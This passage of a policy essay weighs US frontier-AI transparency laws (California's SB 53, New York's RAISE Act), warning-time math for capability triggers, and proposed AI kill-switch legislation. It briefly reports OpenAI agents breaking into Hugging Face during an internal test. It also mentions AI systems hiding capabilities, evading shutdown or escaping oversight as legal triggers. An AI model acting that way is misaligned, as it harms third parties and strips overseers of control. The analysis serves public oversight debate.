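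That is the insurance argument with a very large *L*. If a measure costs $5 million, an expected benefit a thousand times larger is $5 billion, so the 5% chance would have to bring a benefit of $100 billion. This could be right if the stakes are as large as those of an industrial revolution. But Winter and Bullock deny that the possibility of near-infinite harm justifies the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should block a technology until someone proves it safe, and then use a similar argument to justify near-unlimited spending. They defend this by arguing that the spending would hardly slow innovation, the only cost they think matters. A taxpayer might also count what the money could otherwise fund, such as hospitals.

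*Radical Optionality* says its policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI research plateaus and it becomes clear that transformative systems aren't on the horizon. This follows from its first assumption. Citing the paper as proof that transparency rules are worth having even if AI has stalled therefore contradicts what it concedes.

However, the concession applies only if progress stalls and people can tell that it has stalled for good. GPT-5 met neither condition. In the months after a disappointing launch, nobody can tell whether progress has stopped or just paused, so the argument for the rules is only somewhat weaker. If a plateau became clear, companies would have wasted some money on compliance and legislators should repeal the rules, but adopting them would still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

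### Agreement between opponents

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* wrote a joint essay in *Asterisk* with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several of them looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They do disagree about the long run. The three *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", a system that can do virtually everything people can do but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon and doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory.

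Both groups nevertheless want a law requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They also support regular independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and detailed reports in which companies explain why they believe their systems are safe. They write that transparency is beneficial "even if there is no RSI [recursive self-improvement] or strong AGI".

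Their agreement supports the transparency reply because the two groups would put very different values on *p*, which suggests that the case for the rule doesn't depend much on who is right about the pace of AI. They support the rule for different reasons. *AI 2027* warns that a company might automate its own research in secret and get far ahead of anyone who could check it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, with accidents, misuse and unreliable systems along the way. A society gradually adopting such a technology also has uses for information about incidents and test results.

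But the essay asserts that transparency is beneficial without estimating what it costs. Its contributors would use the disclosures but wouldn't have to produce them. The workshop also didn't include the people who wanted fewer rules after GPT-5, so the agreement is between two camps in a debate that has at least three. The contributors also ask for more than the states have enacted. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires an independent audit, and the summaries of internal risks, the disclosures most relevant to the secret progress that worries both groups, go to a state office and not to the public.

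*Radical Optionality* and the joint essay seem to contradict each other about slow progress mostly because they describe different worlds. Winter and Bullock are thinking of a world where transformative AI is clearly not coming, so governments don't need to prepare for it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's world, AI progresses slowly but is still important, and existing systems can do damage. By December 2026 the second case is more relevant. A stall would not have removed GPT-6 Astra or its ability to attack well-defended software. Slow progress makes new dangers less likely, but disclosures about existing ones would still be useful.

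### Does the paperwork make anyone safer?

The Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53 would force companies to plan for speculative misuse at "an impractical level" of detail, drawing them away from harms that are actually happening. It also worried about start-ups, but the final law spares them the heavier duties, and its letter, reprinted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, was partly about a version of the bill with a $100 million compute test that legislators later dropped. The complaint about time spent on hypothetical risks still applies to large companies, and it is stronger if progress is slow.

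Supporters replied that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They are probably right, but if every company would have published the same documents anyway, the law has almost no benefit as well as almost no cost. It helps only where a company would otherwise stop publishing, publish something vague or say something untrue. According to SB 53's findings, some developers do fall short. Companies also change their voluntary promises, as Anthropic did, and a law makes it harder for them to abandon their frameworks without telling anyone.

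People who want stricter rules also complain about paperwork, because a law that makes a company follow its own plan doesn't make the plan good. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation. For a model at that bill's $100 million threshold, the penalty could have reached $10 million. SB 53's $1 million penalty limit is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can incur it.

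The narrow definition of an incident is another weakness. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so under either state's definition the break-in would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that point either way. The laws might therefore miss the year's most alarming incident, which limits the evidence they can collect.

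Disclosures could do some harm. The expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047 warned that people may take published test results as assurances of safety. A long, well-written framework could falsely reassure officials.

The best answer to these complaints is that the rule is a first step. Brookings presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation. Winter and Bullock also see disclosure as a stage, and would next add audits to check whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company is following it. But if progress is slow, later regulation may never come, which would make the rule hard to justify as a first step.

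### Several states, several laws

A company that writes one framework and files it everywhere pays about the same whether one state or five require it. If the states' requirements differ, the fixed cost rises with every new law.

New York nearly added transparency rules that differed substantially from California's. When Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 removed most of the differences between the two laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that both now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

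Another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes some of the act's other provisions as "a marked departure" from California's. Both summaries can be right, because the expensive documents match while the incident deadline, registration, fees and penalties differ. A company can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one everywhere. Registration and fees add costs, though modest ones for companies of this size.

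Winter and Bullock call fears of a patchwork reasonable but "almost purely hypothetical", because the states have regulated frontier development very little. They would prefer a single federal law that replaced the states' transparency rules when it took effect. SB 53 prepares for this in a small way by allowing the state to let companies follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of California's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York has a similar clause but also requires copies of the reports. Congress hasn't yet passed such a rule. The nearest attempt, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), never took effect because the bureau abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

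Winter and Bullock report that none of the AI companies that proposal would have covered objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. This understates it, since the companies also have to run the tests and have a lawyer approve the email, but their response suggests that they didn't expect it to cost much.

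### Trade secrets

Companies that publish their safety practices may reveal information to competitors or attackers. The Chamber of Progress pointed out that even a redacted document could be revealing, because SB 53 makes a company describe "the character and justification" of whatever it removes. An attacker might also learn which weaknesses a developer knows about but hasn't fixed.

SB 53 deals with most of the risk of revealing sensitive information. A company may remove whatever it must from its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit the summaries to staff who need them. A note that a company has removed a description of its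 security systems would probably not help a rival.

However, each protection reduces the benefit. The company decides what counts as a trade secret, and outsiders can't check what it withholds. Winter and Bullock would give the public what a company can release without competitive harm and give a government office the rest. They think state governments generally lack the ability to keep and use the more detailed information, so they would leave it to the federal government. By that standard, California and New York are already collecting some information that would be better held by the federal government. The laws limit the risk by requiring only summaries, but this also limits what the states can learn.

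### A regulator that finds uses for its powers

A sceptic might accept the cost of SB 53 as it stands and still oppose it, because an agency set up to receive reports may soon want to do more. Winter and Bullock raise this objection to their own proposals, warning that a regulator with a hammer may start to "hallucinate nails". They answer that the powers they propose are weak and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies.

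The two state laws differ a great deal here. California's legislature kept control of the main definitions. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and can accept a federal substitute, but it can't create new duties for developers, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York's office may write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It also charges the companies it regulates for its full running costs, which the act doesn't limit. Because those costs don't come out of the state budget, legislators have less reason to keep them down.

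The worry is serious for anyone relying on the insurance argument, because *f* may not stay at $5 million. If it rose to $20 million while the chance of danger fell, the rule in the example would no longer be worth having, and the agency would be unlikely to be the first to say so. Elsewhere in their essay, Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory regimes are more persistent than people expect and expensive to change. They use this against critics who want strict rules now, but it also applies to their own proposal. They say the measures would become redundant after a plateau, but redundant laws often stay in force.

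An expiry date would address much of this. A sceptic who expects slow progress could agree to a transparency rule that ends after a few years unless legislators renew it, and its supporters would then have to show that it was still useful. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an expiry date. The people who fear AI most would object that a distracted legislature could let the rule lapse just when it mattered. That risk is real, but it is smaller for a rule that companies are used to following.

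### Why not wait?

The remaining objection is that even if everything in the formula is right, legislators may have no reason to act now. If progress is slow, a legislature that waits will know more about the technology and write a better law. Winter and Bullock give examples of laws that came too early. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to address home copying of music, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. The US government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up much better.

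The formula also applies to waiting. Delaying the rule by a year saves that year's fixed cost but allows whatever harm the rule would have averted that year. The relevant *p* is therefore the chance that the danger arrives in that year, not that it ever arrives. In the example, waiting is right as long as that chance is below 0.625%. Someone who is confident that nothing dangerous can happen for five years should wait, which would save $25 million, even if they are certain that the danger will come in the sixth.

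This is a better argument than the one people made from GPT-5, because it needs only a claim about the next few years. But waiting works only if someone notices when the chance rises above the break-even point, and company disclosures are one of the main ways an outsider could notice. The legislature must also pass the law and build an office to run it before the danger arrives, and the warning may come too late for that.

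Waiting would also save little money. In the example, a one-year delay would save the companies $5 million in total, so a single mistake about timing would cost far more than many years of justified delay would save. Waiting would be the better choice if the fixed cost were $100 million a year, or if the rule did almost nothing to reduce the loss. To argue that the cost is that high, a sceptic needs a credible estimate of what SB 53 costs a company. Eleven months after the law took effect, a trade group whose members had complied with it would be well placed to publish one.

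## Can a rule that waits for evidence come too late?

People who want more regulation worry more about the harm waiting could do than about what it saves. They make the same complaint about if-then rules and transparency rules, because both rely on evidence of danger appearing early enough for someone to act on it.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report's first edition warned more starkly that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly, a passage the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted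 in an analysis of a draft of SB 53.

The same analysis quotes Governor Newsom's 2024 message vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a bill that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

The disagreement is partly about which mistake is easier to correct. People who fear AI would rather regulate too early, because legislators can repeal a useless rule but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Sceptics answer that legislatures seldom repeal anything. Both are right, and the choice depends on how much warning a rule that waits for evidence would give.

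### How much warning a trigger gives

Suppose a law or safeguard takes 12 months to put in place. This is a realistic figure, since New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and it takes effect in January 2027. A capability measure that doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of time horizons, grows eightfold during that delay. One that doubles every seven months, the older trend, grows about 3.3-fold. If the delay is *L* months and the doubling time is *d* months, the growth is

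2^(*L* ÷ *d*).

The trigger has to be set that far below the dangerous level. If models became dangerous at a time horizon of 80 hours, for example, the trigger would have to be 10 hours at the faster rate and about 24 hours at the slower one. Neither would have been easy to use in early 2026, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to establish that the model had passed 10 hours, and 24 hours was beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

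Some safeguards take longer. Protection against state-backed thieves, for example, might take two years. The faster rate would mean 64-fold growth in that time, so the trigger would have to be 75 minutes. OpenAI's o3 passed that in April 2025.

An early trigger produces more false alarms. If four companies each released a leading model every three months, a trigger set a year ahead of the danger would cover about 16 models before any of them was dangerous. Those false alarms would come from the rule working as intended, not from testing errors.

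The same trigger gives very different amounts of warning depending on the pace of progress. In this table, the trigger is one eighth of the dangerous level and the safeguards take 12 months.

| Pace of progress | Time from trigger to danger | When the safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 months | 6 months | 6 months too late |
| Doubling every 4 months | 12 months | Just in time |
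| Doubling every 7 months | 21 months | 9 months early |
| Doubling every 2 years | 6 years | 5 years early |
| Progress stops between the trigger and the danger | No limit | Ready for a danger that never comes |

Conditional rules therefore work best when AI progress is slow, which is when people need them least. A developer then has years to build the safeguards, although it may also pay for them for years before they are useful. If progress speeds up, a trigger based on the old trend comes too late. This is a realistic worry, given METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

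The table also assumes that progress is smooth and that someone notices at once when a model reaches the trigger. A sudden leap could take a model past both the trigger and the dangerous level in one release.

Karnofsky's original version of the if-then rule largely avoids the problem. A developer whose safeguards are not ready must stop until they are, so it can't reach the dangerous level while it is still building them. The drawback is that the pause has no known length. Anthropic has dropped such a pause from its policy, and no American state law requires one.

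### Amodei's staged path

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed dealing with the dilemma in stages. Governments should start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Disclosures would show how likely and how severe the risks were, and legislators could then write narrow rules against the ones that proved real. "If truly strong evidence of risks emerges, then rules should be proportionately strong", he wrote.

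He gave several reasons for not starting with stricter rules. Regulation imposes costs on people who don't believe in the danger, and he accepted that they might be right. Rules that are too prescriptive can turn into "safety theater", which wastes time and makes later safety laws look silly. He also thought extreme demands in 2023 and 2024 had provoked a backlash.

However, in the same essay he wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could be as little as one or two years away. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, by Shakeel Hashim, argues that his policy proposals don't fit that timeline. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53 until September 2025. Hashim asks why anyone should expect binding rules in less than a year when a light transparency law took almost three. He also complains that Amodei sometimes defends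 the staged path as wise and sometimes as all that politicians will accept, without committing to either.

Hashim's three years somewhat overstate the delay, since legislators did not start work the day ChatGPT appeared. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 became law a year after that bill was vetoed. But even one year allows eightfold growth at the faster rate, and Congress is slower than California's legislature. Amodei can reply that he was describing a possibility, and that he also wrote that powerful AI might be considerably further off. That defence is weak because he calls the near date a "decent chance", so the staged path would fail in a case he takes seriously.

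Amodei moved to the next stage only five months later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and cited the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if one of these dangers posed an unacceptable risk, and there would be protection against political favouritism.

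He also more or less answered Hashim's question about which defence he meant, by giving both. He wrote that the earlier measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". He still thought stricter rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have targeted the wrong things. Anthropic had repeatedly had this problem with its own safety policy. A fixed list of requirements for future models could lead staff to spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that hardly mattered, while the list missed some of the biggest risks.

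Events since then partly support both men. Amodei changed his view quickly once he thought the evidence had arrived, as the staged path requires. Politicians moved more slowly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using fear as marketing. In October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The September accord between President Trump and the companies was voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described an "uphill battle" for the new Congress. By early December, six months had passed since Amodei's second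 essay, enough time for a measure that doubles every four months to grow almost threefold.

### Duties tied to a release

A rule can also come too late if it takes effect at the wrong moment. Many disclosure duties apply when a company releases a model, which is convenient because that is when companies already test models and publish safety reports.

Some people who want better disclosure think tying it to a model's release is a mistake. Companies are usually in a hurry before a release, so safety researchers have to rush out any documents that could delay it, whatever the quality. The timing also suggests that a model is safe until customers can use it. But a company may have used it internally for months, and in that time someone could steal it or it could do damage on the company's own systems. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face, and Broadband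 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not released the model involved.

The proposed alternative is for companies to report on a regular schedule, such as every three months. The report would also cover any unreleased model that was clearly more capable than the company's public ones and had been used internally for longer than a set period. To protect commercial plans, the company could publish the details a few months later. Another option is to require the report within a month after a release, which would at least remove the pressure to finish it beforehand.

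California has adopted part of this idea in SB 53, which sets a quarterly schedule for confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. The July 2025 draft that the Assembly committee analysed would have had developers publish those internal assessments on their websites, on a schedule each developer chose.

Reports on a fixed schedule can also come too late. If a company starts using a new model the day after it files a report, nobody outside hears about the model for almost three months. Until then, outsiders have to treat the results for the previous model as evidence about the new one. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are strong enough for the models it might build over the next six months or so. If capability doubles every four months, those safeguards must cope with almost three times the current capability. If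 it doubles every two months, they must cope with eight times, which few companies could promise. Companies would then have to report more often, when their staff had the least time to write reports.

Requiring companies to report on models before using them internally would close the gap, but it would bring back the rush earlier, and companies would strongly resist describing models they had not announced. A scheduled report is probably the better choice while progress is fairly steady. People who expect a sudden acceleration have good reason to want something faster.

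### Preparing before the evidence arrives

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, explains why transparency laws might not lead to stricter rules. It calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. ARI objects that the law lacks audits, that no agency can update it, and that a developer who thought the risks were unimportant could publish a framework that amounted to doing nothing. SB 53 also gives nobody emergency powers, and it does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

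This last gap is the most serious for the staged path. Disclosure is supposed to produce the evidence for action, but under SB 53 a developer could report its own alarming evidence and continue, unless it had committed otherwise in its own framework.

Legislators could write the stricter rule now and start it later. The Assembly committee proposed this for SB 53 in July 2025, when its amendments would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Setting the date years ahead helps by giving companies time to prepare and opponents time to argue for repeal. But the date stays the same whatever happens to AI. If a capability measure doubled every seven months, it would grow more than 200-fold between July 2025 and January 2030. If progress stopped, companies would still have to start paying for audits in 2030.

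A capability trigger would adjust to the pace of progress but would need a reliable test. A law could set both a date by which the state must have qualified auditors and a capability at which developers must hire them. People writing rules in advance may still guess the wrong risks, as Amodei objects, so the deferred requirements should probably be general, such as a duty to pass an outside test, with the details left until later.

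The government can also shorten the delay itself by building expertise early, as *Radical Optionality* proposes. In the 80-hour example, cutting the delay from 12 months to 6 would move the trigger from 10 hours to about 28 at the faster rate, so the rule would cover fewer harmless models and still give enough warning. That would reduce both the false alarms that sceptics dislike and the risk of acting too late that worries others. However, the government might pay for experts who can detect a danger when no law lets anyone act on it.

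ARI proposes letting a federal agency change which models the law covers and what companies must report. It argues that California, which passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, can probably fix its own law, while Congress can take years to change a law even when most people agree. That slowness is also a reason to be careful about overriding state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but if Congress got it wrong or let it go out of date, no state could fill the gap. It is also politically easier for states to act now that Democrats have taken full control of six more of them in the November elections, as Lau and colleagues report.

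### Emergency powers

If a danger appears without warning, governments can respond only with powers they already have. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments have no infrastructure for detecting an AI crisis or responding to one. It describes a hypothetical regulator that learns of an imminent emergency and needs to shut down several companies' systems at once.

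The American government has already found a way to shut down a model. Two days after Amodei's essay called for a narrow power to block dangerous releases, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic. It became a worldwide shutdown because the company couldn't check its users' nationality. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The order avoided the long delays of legislation, but it had none of the limits that Amodei wanted. Both sides of the regulation debate have reason to prefer a power set out in law, because an improvised one can be misused and can also fail to cover a real danger.

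The main federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. As described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The idea predates the break-in, since SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would also have required shutdown capabilities.

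Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Developers would report covered incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Events that could lead to an order include a system trying to hide its capabilities, evade shutdown or escape human oversight, as well as large loss of life or economic damage, according to *Congress Introduces AI Kill Switch Bill After OpenAI Cybersecurity Incident*. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

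The bill would probably not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill also covers only systems that earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, a model would be exempt in its first year, when people know least about it.

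Fifteen days is also a long time in an emergency. A model that was spreading or attacking other systems could do most of its damage before the report was due. The government would still depend on private companies to operate the switch, as the German broadcaster DW observed.

Among opponents, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a shutdown power, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted to pause AI development, which suggests that an official might be popular for ordering a shutdown even if it was unnecessary. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, as its title shows. A mistaken order could do harm if hospitals, banks or power companies depended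 on the model, and a hostile government or criminal could try to gain control of the switch.

Some limits would reduce these risks. An order could expire after a few days unless a court extended it, and the law could require the agency to publish its evidence afterwards. The power could apply first to the dangerous function, such as internet access, and to the whole system only if that failed. Tighter limits would make abuse harder but could slow the response, so legislators would have to decide how much delay to accept.

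In May 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel, supported by 11 other MPs, proposed a similar measure, TechRound reported. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. The phrase is broad, and ministers would probably have to interpret it within hours.

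Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends, but the bill was still in committee in late November. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January and is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for some frontier-safety rules, with proposals ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.
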